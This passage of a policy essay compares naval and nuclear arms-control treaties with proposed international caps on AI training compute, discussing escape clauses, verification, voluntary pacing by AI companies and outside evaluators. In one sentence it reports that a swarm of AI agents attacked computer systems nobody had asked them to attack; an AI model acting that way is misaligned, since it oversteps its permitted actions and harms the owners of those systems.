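If G's ceiling of 5 million chips covers only its territory, G complies even if its companies use 6 million, as long as the excess is abroad. A national ceiling of 5 million would count the chips abroad too. H also needs a territorial ceiling, because otherwise companies could place large numbers of chips there and hide their use of them behind local subsidiaries. The national count is harder to check, because a tank crew's uniform identifies its country, while a cloud customer can be a shell company and can change from hour to hour. Inspectors would need the data centre's customer records, which the operator would probably consider confidential.

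Neither count works if H stays out of the treaty and refuses inspection. The CFE Treaty partly addressed equipment outside its limits by letting a party withdraw if another party built up so much of it that the increase posed "an obvious threat to the balance of forces". A compute treaty could include a similar right to withdraw, but that right would deter only build-ups that others could see. Export controls might do more, as long as the parties controlled the supply of chips.

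### Runs under another name

A government could recreate the naval infantry dispute under a compute cap by training a large model on chips belonging to its armed forces or intelligence services and claiming that those chips were exempt. Companies could also mislabel training, as Dean and Larsen fear. The text of a cap could borrow the June 1991 wording, counting every advanced chip "irrespective of assignment" and then listing the exceptions.

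A compute treaty would also need numerical limits on its exemptions. The 430 naval aircraft and the 1,701 rocket-force vehicles were tolerable because neither category could grow. A compute treaty might likewise exempt 50,000 chips for military use, so that mislabelling could free at most that many, enough for about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in three months at half of peak speed. To be harmless under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, an exemption would have to be far smaller than most militaries would probably accept.

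### Ceilings that outlive their map

Flank limits also have a likely counterpart in limits on a single data centre or region. If a treaty allowed 100,000 chips per site, a company could build two sites on opposite sides of a road and connect them with fibre. The treaty would therefore have to define a site by its network connections rather than its physical boundary. Even that definition could become obsolete if developers learned to train well across long distances.

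National limits could become just as outdated. A cap on the United States and China alone would fit the present distribution of chips, but companies might then build data centres in countries with cheap power and no cap. A compute treaty has good reason to let new members join from the start, given the gap that the Baltic states left in the CFE Treaty.

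## Raising or lowering the ceiling afterwards

Negotiators setting a ceiling can't know what the parties will want ten years later or what countries outside the treaty will build. The naval treaties of 1930 and 1936 therefore let a party exceed its limits under stated conditions. The nuclear treaties signed between 1991 and 2010 instead each set lower limits than the last. A compute cap might eventually need to rise, but it would need to fall much sooner, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute every year.

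### An escape clause for Britain

The London treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of only three navies. France and Italy stayed outside these limits because Italy demanded equality with France, and France wanted a fleet at least 240,000 tons larger than Italy's. Britain had to be able to match both in the Mediterranean, so it was reluctant to promise a fixed total. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) describes how the delegates saved the three-power agreement with Article 21, an escalator clause. Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state, had accepted the reasoning behind the clause in 1927, when he wrote that British cruiser and destroyer strength would always depend partly on the French and Italian navies.

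The clause, in the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, has three steps:

1. A party decides that new building by a country outside the limits materially affects its own security. Nobody else has to agree.
2. It tells the other two parties how much extra tonnage it needs, in which categories and why. It may then go ahead.
3. The other two may add tonnage in proportion.

The third step protected the ratio between the fleets, but it also meant a French programme aimed at Italy could lead to a larger Japanese navy. American officials disagreed about whether the United States could respond to extra British light cruisers by building heavy ones.

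Britain used the clause, Article 21, in 1936, the treaty's last year. It wanted to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its 150,000-ton limit and hoped to arrange this through friendly negotiation. The United States replied that it would prefer Britain to invoke Article 21, and reserved the right to a proportionate increase (Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*). Britain gave notice on 15 July. The United States followed "very reluctantly", according to The New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), and Japan announced that it would keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines above its own limits (Papers Past's *Old Naval Vessels*). In December Britain invoked the clause again to keep five old cruisers, and Japan responded by keeping one, the 3,120-ton Tsushima (Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador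 (Saito) to the Secretary of State*).

In each case the navies kept old ships rather than building new ones. Article 21 could be invoked only in response to new construction by an outsider, but Samuel Hoare, the navy minister, gave Parliament a looser reason in Hansard (1936): the international situation had deteriorated, and no power would want to scrap serviceable vessels then. The Americans had told him they would not object. They had little reason to, since the treaty expired on 31 December and, without the clause, Britain would have had to scrap the five cruisers just days before it became free to keep them.

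### Japan gives notice

Article 21 gave no remedy to a party that was unhappy with its own share. Japan's remedy was the Washington Treaty's termination clause, which let any party end the treaty for all five on two years' notice, without giving a reason. The treaty could not end before 31 December 1936.

In June 1934, Japanese naval officers of captain's rank and above petitioned for Japan to abandon the treaty, and by September the government had adopted that policy. In talks in London that autumn, Japan proposed a "common upper limit" for every navy, and its ambassador suggested that Japan might choose not to build up to it. The Americans wanted to cut all the fleets by 20 percent and keep the ratio.

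British ministers then devised a compromise called the "sloping line", under which Japan would stay close to its existing strength until 1942 and afterwards narrow the gap with Britain. This schedule for changing an unequal ceiling answered the complaint that the treaties made Japan permanently inferior. But the Japanese would not commit to a smaller navy even for a few years. The British kept the plan from the Americans, who would certainly have rejected it. Japan delivered its notice on 29 December 1934.

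The treaties still required another conference, which opened in London on 9 December 1935. Japan offered to let Britain exceed the common limit because of its wider responsibilities, but insisted on equality with the United States. No other power accepted the plan, and the Japanese delegation left on 15 January 1936.

### Guns of 14 inches, then 16

The remaining powers wrote the second London treaty knowing that Japan would probably not join. Hall notes that Roosevelt had already asked for an escape clause in case a non-member built beyond the limits. The treaty text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, contains several escape clauses.

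| Article | Event | What a party could then do | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A Washington signatory fails to accept the 14-inch gun limit | Put 16-inch guns on battleships | Until 1 April 1937 at the latest |
| 6 | Another power's cruiser building affects its security | Build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons instead of 8,000 | The usual four months' notice of each ship |
| 24 | It goes to war | Suspend any or all of its obligations | None |
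| 25 | A non-member authorises, builds or acquires a ship beyond the limits | Exceed the limits as far as its security requires | Three months, for consultation |
| 26 | Any other change of circumstances affects its security | Change its declared building programme for the year | Three months, for consultation |

Japan refused to accept the 14-inch gun limit, as the Office of the Historian records, so the limit automatically rose to 16 inches on 1 April 1937, almost four months before the treaty entered into force. Britain was left with the smaller guns because it had acted on the 14-inch limit early, laying down two battleships in January and ordering 14-inch guns for them. The United States had designed its North Carolina class to take either size and switched to 16-inch guns.

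The treaty's supporters also loosened its terms to gain members. Britain signed separate agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union in July 1937. The Soviet Union got an exemption for its Far Eastern fleet and permission for seven cruisers with larger guns than the treaty allowed. Germany got two more heavy cruisers than an earlier agreement had permitted.

### From 35,000 tons to 45,000

Raising the tonnage limit required evidence. In February 1938 a member of Parliament asked about reports that Japan was building battleships of 43,000 tons (Hansard, 1938), and Time gave a figure of 46,000. Britain, France and the United States asked Japan whether the reports were true. On 12 February Japan refused to reveal its plans, arguing that exchanging information would not bring about fair disarmament while there was no limit on quantity (ibiblio).

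Article 25 applied only if a non-member had authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship. On 8 March, the American secretary of state, Hull (1938), admitted privately that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of one (*The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*). He preferred Article 26, which required only a change of circumstances, although its text let a party depart only from its building programme. In a later telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he agreed to use Article 25 and suggested arguing, in the absence of proof, that Japan's refusal to answer left the parties no alternative but to accept the reports of such a ship. Britain gave the same reason in its formal notice, published with the American one on 1 April (Papers Past's *Navy Strength*).

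France said it would keep to 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that limit. Japanese naval circles said that a country with a weaker navy needed secrecy. The Times, quoted in Papers Past's *Naval Expansion*, thought there was "a bare possibility" that the three months' wait would make the larger ships unnecessary.

Hull, for the United States, wanted no limit on tonnage or guns during the life of the treaty, while Britain did not want ships above 42,500 tons. On 30 June Britain, the United States and France signed a protocol that set the limit at 45,000 tons and left guns at 16 inches. The navy minister, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that the tonnage limit was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest the parties could agree on (Hansard (1938)). Britain would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being, and hoped that other European navies would do the same.

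Germany signed a matching protocol the same day, and the Soviet Union did so on 6 July (UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Anglo-Soviet Agreement of 17 July 1937* (1938)). Italy joined the main protocol on 2 December (UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938)).

The reports about Japan were right but greatly understated the size of its ships. Yamato, which Japan had laid down in November 1937, displaced more than 60,000 tons, so a ship at the new limit would be at least a quarter lighter.

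### Did the clauses prolong restraint?

Hall thinks the 1936 clauses were loopholes "big enough to steam a battleship through". In his view, the late naval agreements did not change what their signatories did, because they forbade only what a party would not or could not do anyway.

The 1938 negotiations suggest that they had slightly more effect than that. The United States at first refused any limit but eventually accepted two. It designed its Iowa-class battleships to the 45,000-ton figure. Britain planned its Lion class at about 40,500 tons, close to its voluntary limit, but never completed any of the ships. It is uncertain how much larger the American ships would have been without the limit, because they also had to fit through the Panama Canal.

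The clauses also let the remaining members respond to Japan together when Hull was considering acting alone, but they gave Japan no reason to stop. If Japan did stop, the treaty's only provision for lowering the limit again was a conference planned for 1941 to consider smaller battleships, and the war had begun by then.

The 1930 clause is more likely than the 1936 clauses to have prolonged restraint. Without it, Britain might well have refused a fixed ceiling while France and Italy were free to build, and the three-power treaty might never have been signed. The 1936 clauses mostly gave the parties an orderly way to end the limits, since Japan, the country the others feared most, had already left.

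### The nuclear ceilings come down

The nuclear powers lowered their ceilings through a series of deadlines in START I. Later treaties replaced its limits with lower ones.

| Agreement | Warheads | Missiles and bombers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I, first step | 9,150 | 2,100 | 5 Dec 1997 |
| START I, second step | 7,950 | 1,900 | 5 Dec 1999 |
| START I, third step | 6,000 | 1,600 | 5 Dec 2001 |
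| START II, first step | 3,800–4,250 | No new ceiling | 5 Dec 2001, later 31 Dec 2004 |
| START II, second step | 3,000–3,500 | No new ceiling | 1 Jan 2003, later 31 Dec 2007 |
| SORT | 1,700–2,200 | None | 31 Dec 2012 |
| New START | 1,550 | 700 deployed; 800 launchers and bombers in all | 5 Feb 2018 |

START II never took effect. In 1997 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin outlined a START III with 2,000 to 2,500 warheads, but they intended to negotiate it once START II was in force. Meanwhile, the US Congress barred the government from going below START I's levels until START II took effect, which turned a ceiling into a minimum, as had happened under the Vinson-Trammell Act.

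### Real cuts and changed counts

Both countries met START I's final deadline. In the data they exchanged under the treaty, the United States had 10,563 attributed warheads in September 1990 and about 5,950 in December 2001. The Soviet Union had 10,271, and Russia ended with about 5,520. The counting rules stayed the same throughout, so the forces really did shrink. American missiles and bombers fell from 2,246 to about 1,240, and the two countries destroyed silos and submarine launch tubes and cut up bombers. START I did not require them to destroy the warheads themselves, and both kept many in storage.

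The later numbers are much less comparable. Within about 19 months, the American force appeared in three official counts:

| Date | Rules | American warheads |
|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | START I | 5,916 |
| December 2009 | SORT, as the United States read it | 1,968 |
| February 2011 | New START | 1,800 |

Little of the fall from 5,916 to 1,800 happened between those dates. START I still counted a full load on missiles that crews had partly unloaded, and it counted empty silos and converted bombers until their owner eliminated them by the agreed procedures. SORT had no counting rules, and the United States counted the warheads on its missiles and those kept at bomber bases. New START counted each bomber as one warhead instead of counting the weapons kept at bomber bases.

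The effect of New START is clearer if one starts from its own first count.

| | February 2011 | February 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| US warheads | 1,800 | 1,350 |
| US deployed missiles and bombers | 882 | 652 |
| Russian warheads | 1,537 | 1,444 |
| Russian deployed missiles and bombers | 521 | 527 |

The United States had to make cuts, but Russia was already below both ceilings when the treaty took effect and could have added 179 missiles and bombers without breaking it. The treaty still had some value to the United States because it limited how far Russia could rebuild.

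The count of the whole American stockpile, which includes stored and short-range weapons, doesn't depend on treaty rules. The Pentagon later disclosed that the stockpile had fallen from about 19,000 warheads in 1991 to about 5,100 in 2009. Much of that reduction happened outside the treaties. In 1991, for example, President George H. W. Bush withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for an agreement, and Gorbachev responded in kind.

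### Why each step followed, and why they stopped

The end of the Cold War left both governments with far more weapons than they had plans to use. Russia also couldn't afford to replace Soviet missiles as they wore out. By July 2009 it had 809 missiles and bombers as counted under START I's rules, about half the number allowed. In November 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would cut its deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, with or without a treaty. Vladimir Putin wanted the commitment in writing, and SORT used the same range. Costlow's argument that arms control ratifies cuts governments have already chosen fits SORT better than any other treaty in the series.

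Inspection made the later steps easier. SORT had no inspections of its own, but START I's inspections continued until December 2009, so each side could still see roughly what the other had. New START's negotiators could adapt definitions and procedures that both militaries had used for fifteen years. Both governments tolerated fourteen months without inspections between START I and New START because they expected the gap to be short.

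These conditions disappeared at different times. The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 ended START II but did not prevent SORT or New START. In June 2013 President Obama proposed cutting deployed strategic warheads by up to another third. By then Russia had little surplus left to give up, and it wanted any further talks to include other nuclear powers and cover missile defences and accurate non-nuclear weapons. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended most of the remaining cooperation. In 2021 the two governments gave New START the one five-year extension it allowed, without changing its limits, and it expired in February 2026.

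China's growing arsenal posed the same problem for New START as the French and Italian navies had posed in 1930, because a country outside the treaty was building while the parties were bound. New START had no escalator clause, so a party that wanted more warheads because of China could have sought an amendment or withdrawn on three months' notice, but it couldn't raise its own ceiling and stay in the treaty.

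### A cap that loosens by itself

A fixed compute cap would allow more capable AI every year as algorithms improved, whereas a fixed ceiling of 1,550 warheads would still allow 1,550 warheads ten years later.

To hold effective compute at its starting level, governments would have to keep lowering the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

| Years after the start | Cap if efficiency triples yearly | Cap if it grows sixfold yearly |
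|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^20 |

The cap would fall below 10^22 FLOP, the level under which the draft has no oversight, after about four years at the slower rate or two and a half at the faster. Sixteen H100s, the most an owner could keep unmonitored, would reach the slower rate's five-year cap in three days. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this. If they held the yearly gain to 1.5 times, the cap after five years would be about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

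The nuclear ceiling fell slowly by comparison, from START I's 6,000 warheads to New START's 1,550 in a little over sixteen years, and partly because the counting rules changed. If efficiency tripled every year, a compute cap would have to be cut by the same proportion every 15 months. Reviews would also have to be far more frequent than in the naval treaties. The National Library of New Zealand's text of the Washington Treaty provides for a conference on "technical and scientific developments" after eight years.

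Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. They want few countries to have a say in changes so that the parties can act quickly, which would avoid the years of delay that START II faced in two legislatures. But if either the United States or China blocked a cut, the unchanged limit would become looser in practice, so a government that wanted faster AI development would only have to delay.

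START I avoided this problem by fixing all three steps before anyone signed. A compute treaty could likewise schedule yearly cuts that take effect unless the parties agree to skip one. The size of the cuts would be hard to choose because estimates of algorithmic progress vary so much. The parties could start with a cautious schedule and correct it using what inspectors learn from supervised training runs. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority of members can tighten existing limits, and the change binds everyone without a new ratification. The United States and China would probably be much less willing to let a majority bind them on compute.

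### Five years, then another agreement

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July workshop paper, considers which "relaxation conditions" should have to be met before governments raise a compute cap. He assumes that NATO's members and China have signed, and that some weaker AI developers remain outside. None of the earlier weapons and environmental treaties he examined specified an achievement that would end the treaty. Most of their exit clauses cover a country that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

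He compares possible conditions mainly by how accurately they would show that the danger has passed. He also considers how much freedom they leave governments, how easily the parties could check them and whether they have a precedent.

- A fixed expiry date is easy to check but arrives whether or not AI has become safer. Developers could also spend the time before it preparing to expand.
- An absence of AI accidents and misuse would be weak evidence, because models built without the cap might behave differently. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose.
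- Progress in safety research would be the most accurate condition, but nobody has specified how much progress is enough. Finke describes one system that withstood 3,000 hours of attacks, in the sense that no tester made it produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When the challenge opened to the public, several people managed this within five days.

Finke therefore recommends restricting training first and deciding on the conditions later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose tests covering uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to accept the tests, and if they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

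The five-year term has two weaknesses. Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under a fixed cap, but his recommendation includes no way to lower the cap. If efficiency tripled each year, a run at the cap would have 243 times as much effective compute after five years, before anyone had met a condition for relaxing it. The extension also needs agreement, so a country that wanted the limits to end could refuse both the tests and the extra two years. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of signatories might be enough, but this would help only if the group did not include that country.

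He based the four-month notice period on how fast an outsider could catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt site would take twelve. If a non-member acquired enough chips and began to build, a member that gave notice at once would be free to respond by the time the site was ready. The notice period is short but not unusual, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a study he cites. START I required six months' notice.

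The Washington Treaty required two years' notice of withdrawal, which gave other navies time to design new ships while Japan was still bound. Four months' notice under a compute treaty would give much less warning of a training run, because the country leaving would already own the chips. With 13,000 H100s, it could prepare its code and data during the notice period and finish a 10^26 FLOP run three months after it ends. The other parties would have seven months from the notice to the finished model, provided the country waited for the notice to expire before starting the run.

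Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if there were no capable outsiders, partly because of what he calls the relative success of the Washington Treaty. The treaty is a poor precedent for leaving the clause out, because it had one and Japan used it at the first opportunity. Finke also places Japan's notice of withdrawal at the end of a 24-year period, but Japan gave it less than thirteen years after the treaty was signed.

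An escalator clause would give members a less drastic response than withdrawal if a non-member trained a model above the cap. They could raise their own cap to the same level and keep the inspections. Like Hull, they would have difficulty proving that the outsider had exceeded the limit, probably greater difficulty than he did, because Japan had to hide a battleship and a training run leaves far less to see. Raising the cap would make sense only if the members mainly feared falling behind. Scher and colleagues fear the models themselves, so for them a second dangerous model would add to the risk from the first.

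## Keeping to a ceiling without a treaty in force

When a treaty expires or a legislature won't approve one, each government can still promise to stay within its limits as long as the other does. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on such promises to limit their missiles and bombers from October 1977 to November 1986. AI companies have been discussing a voluntary slowdown since September 2026, but they have no treaty whose limits they could follow.

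### Matching statements in 1977

The SALT I Interim Agreement was due to expire on 3 October 1977, and the Ford administration had hoped to replace it by then. Ford Library Museum's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, a top-secret planning paper, would have left the Backfire bomber and shorter-range cruise missiles unlimited for the time being to get a new agreement. Talks were still going on as the date approached, and on 23 September the Carter administration declared that it would do nothing inconsistent with the expiring agreement while they continued, provided the Soviet Union showed similar restraint. The Soviet Union issued a matching statement within days.

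The two governments signed nothing. American law barred the president from agreeing to limit US forces except by treaty or act of Congress, but the administration could present its statement as a policy it was free to change.

The promise also had some help from the ABM Treaty of 1972, which was still in force and had no end date. As NTI explains, the Interim Agreement used the Standing Consultative Commission, which the ABM Treaty had set up. Because the commission could go on meeting and the treaty's ban on interfering with satellites continued, each side could still count the other's launchers and ask about anything odd. The Soviet Union kept retiring older missile submarines as new ones put to sea, which kept it within the expired limit of 62 modern submarines.

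### Six years of an unratified treaty

Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on SALT II in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Later that year he said the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but as president he said in May 1982 that he would do nothing to undercut the SALT agreements if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

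The limits that came closest to constraining the United States were 1,200 launchers for missiles with MIRVs and a combined 1,320 for those launchers and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. The table tracks the American count.

| Date | Change | MIRVed launchers (limit 1,200) | Launchers plus cruise-missile bombers (limit 1,320) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1985 | 550 on land, 496 on older submarines, 144 on six new Trident submarines | 1,190 | Below the limit |
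| Autumn 1985 | Seventh Trident submarine adds 24; the navy disables 16 on USS Sam Rayburn | 1,198 | Below the limit |
| 1986 | Eighth Trident submarine adds 24; two older submarines give up 32 | 1,190 | At or below the limit |
| 28 November 1986 | Air Force fields its 131st bomber with cruise missiles | 1,190 | 1,321 |

In 1985 Reagan retired the Sam Rayburn, an old but working submarine, to stay within a treaty that the Senate had never approved. Otherwise the count would have reached 1,214 that year.

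The United States and the Soviet Union informally kept to most of SALT II's limits on growth, but not to its main reduction. The Soviet Union never made the cut from 2,504 launchers and bombers to 2,250 that the treaty had scheduled for 1981.

In 1984 and 1985 Reagan declared that the Soviet Union had broken its promise to observe the treaty. His administration complained about the SS-25 and encrypted test data, and also charged that the Soviet Union had probably deployed the banned SS-16 and had exceeded even its original total of 2,504. Moscow denied the charges and complained that new American missiles in Europe circumvented the treaty.

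### How Reagan stopped

Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to abandon the limits, while Secretary of State George Shultz preferred to keep them. Opponents of a break pointed out that the Soviet Union had missile production lines running and could expand faster. In June 1985 the Senate voted 90 to 5 to urge continued restraint, and Reagan agreed that month to keep observing the limits. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records his condition that the Soviet Union exercise comparable restraint. He also expected the Soviet Union to negotiate seriously in Geneva on reductions.

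On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that future American forces would depend on the Soviet threat rather than the SALT limits. He still retired the two older submarines, but said this was because they were too expensive to keep. The House of Representatives tried to withhold money for exceeding the limits, but dropped the provision in October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik. The United States deployed the 131st bomber in November, six months after the announcement. SALT II would have required the same six months' notice if it had been in force, though its term would have ended by then.

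The Soviet government replied in December that it would keep to the limits for the time being. Neither side rushed to build launchers, and by 1989 both had fewer than at the start of the decade. The number of warheads kept growing, as it had while the promises lasted. *SALT Treaties* judges that the Interim Agreement and the unratified SALT II bridged the years until START. That seems fair for launchers, but it is harder to credit the promises with much else, since both governments had other uses for their money and negotiations resumed in 1985.

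### What made the promises workable

American and Soviet negotiators had already spent years agreeing on what counted as a launcher and how many each side could have. A president therefore needed only to say that he would stay below that number, which did not require 67 votes in the Senate. Reagan could also accept limits he disliked because he could drop them at any time.

A broken promise would not have been disastrous either. New submarines took years to build, usually in view of satellites, so the other side would have had time to respond before the balance changed much. Because each side could respond, both governments had a reason to keep their word.

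But SALT II's regular exchange of data never began, because the treaty never entered into force. The two sides' promises to observe it also gave them no way to settle what the treaty had left vague. They could argue about the SS-25 in the commission, but an American president could decide alone that the Soviet answer was unsatisfactory and stop complying. Any new limit would have required the kind of negotiation that the promises had let them avoid.

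### New START after its expiry

New START relied largely on promises for its last three years. Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would respect the ceilings. The United States then withheld its own data and notifications. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly at times.

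This uncertainty makes New START harder to observe informally than SALT II, because its best-known limit, 1,550 deployed warheads, depended most on inspectors for verification.

In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump said the idea sounded good, but on 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired, he called for a new one instead. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) describe a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a future agreement. The following week the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as it saw the United States doing so.

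The six months passed without progress. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed Washington for the treaty's end. He told the state outlet Sputnik, in *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), that the United States had said it was ready to use its spare nuclear capacity. He presumably meant its ability to load stored warheads onto existing missiles. On 5 August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Its source said the two governments were not discussing the subject and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

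By late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In November the American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, said a new treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible (RIA Novosti, *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений*, 2026).

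Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen three days later. They promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000.

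Neither the United States nor Russia is known to have exceeded New START's ceilings as of early December 2026. But the basis for restraint is weaker than it was in 1977, because Lavrov's conditional promise has no clear American counterpart and the treaty's commission ended with the treaty. The United States could also quickly add 448 warheads by reopening the 56 submarine tubes it had disabled and loading each with a missile carrying eight warheads. It could reverse this expansion just as easily, but Russia would have trouble telling how far it had gone.

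### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

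1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second step is harder for companies than exchanging statements was for the superpowers, because competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

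The heads of several other companies responded within hours. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the idea. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA disagreed, and Washington called the idea a hoax. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards but said pacing did not mean stopping.

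*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also impose a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI, and block training or release when safety had not kept up with capability. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

This time Anthropic set specific delays. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Parekh adds that the company has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters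 against misuse improve, and that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law. If a company finished a frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would still let it use its newest model for capabilities research about 85 percent of the time. With a 90-day wait, it could start using each model only as it finished the next, so its research would always rely on the previous generation. Both rules exempt safety work, which leaves the company to decide which research counts as safety.

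The six-week delay could be more damaging. Amodei notes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead.

### No common number

Pachocki proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss but did not set a value for the first one. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, his example of a milestone for passing a limit is a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. Speaking for Anthropic, Kaplan said he was eager to work on shared measures. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and said it was imperative to keep building smarter AI.

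The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took his staff through three proposals the industry has discussed, and says the companies will probably find it hard to agree. As of early December 2026, the companies have no known common number. Anthropic's 14-day rule applies only to Anthropic, and none of the other companies is known to have matched it.

Unlike the SALT promises, Anthropic's steps also don't depend on what rivals do. Reagan offered restraint in return for Soviet restraint, so the Soviet Union had something to lose by building. A company that ignores Anthropic's delay gains six weeks. Amodei relies on a different incentive, which he calls a race to the top. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This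 might spread the use of embedded evaluators, whose presence is easy to confirm, but it would put much less pressure on a company to observe a waiting period that outsiders couldn't see.

### Evaluators in place of inspectors

When treaty inspections stopped, the superpowers could still monitor each other's weapons by satellite. AI companies have never inspected one another and have no comparable way to see a rival's work before release. OpenAI can test a Claude model once Anthropic sells access to it, but can't tell whether Anthropic used that model for research ten days after training it.

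Anthropic offers two partial substitutes. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it publishes figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its compute. It also plans to have evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures from inside the company.

An early outside assessment of an AI company faced the same trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe in arms inspections, though the rivals were companies rather than states. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR, an independent evaluation group, could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to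 withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

An evaluator with no models of its own may get more access than a competitor would, because the company has less to fear from what the evaluator learns. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings. But under New START, American inspectors counted Russian re-entry vehicles themselves and reported to their own government, whereas OpenAI would have to trust METR's judgement of Anthropic without seeing most of the evidence. Anthropic would have to do the same if METR assessed OpenAI.

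## Judging where the comparison with compute breaks down

Ships, tanks and missiles are a stock, so inspectors can count them on any day and watch engineers cut them up. A navy that exceeded its tonnage limit could return to compliance by scrapping a ship. Training compute is a flow, a number of operations performed over a period, and when a run ends, only the records and the model remain. A government could order the developer to delete the model, but other governments couldn't be sure that no copy survived.

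A compute cap is harder to enforce than a weapons ceiling because an illegal training run has to stay hidden only until it finishes, while a country with ten missiles too many has to hide them for as long as it keeps them. If monitors had a 5 percent chance of noticing a violation in any month, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding missiles hidden for five years (1 − 0.95^60), but only a 14 percent chance of catching a three-month training run before it finished.

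A cap on training runs also can't reduce what already exists, such as the 50 to 100 models that already exceeded Scher and colleagues' limit when they proposed it. Chips, however, are a stock, so a ceiling on the number a country owns would work more like a naval treaty, though it would also restrict every other use of the chips.

### Models that spread

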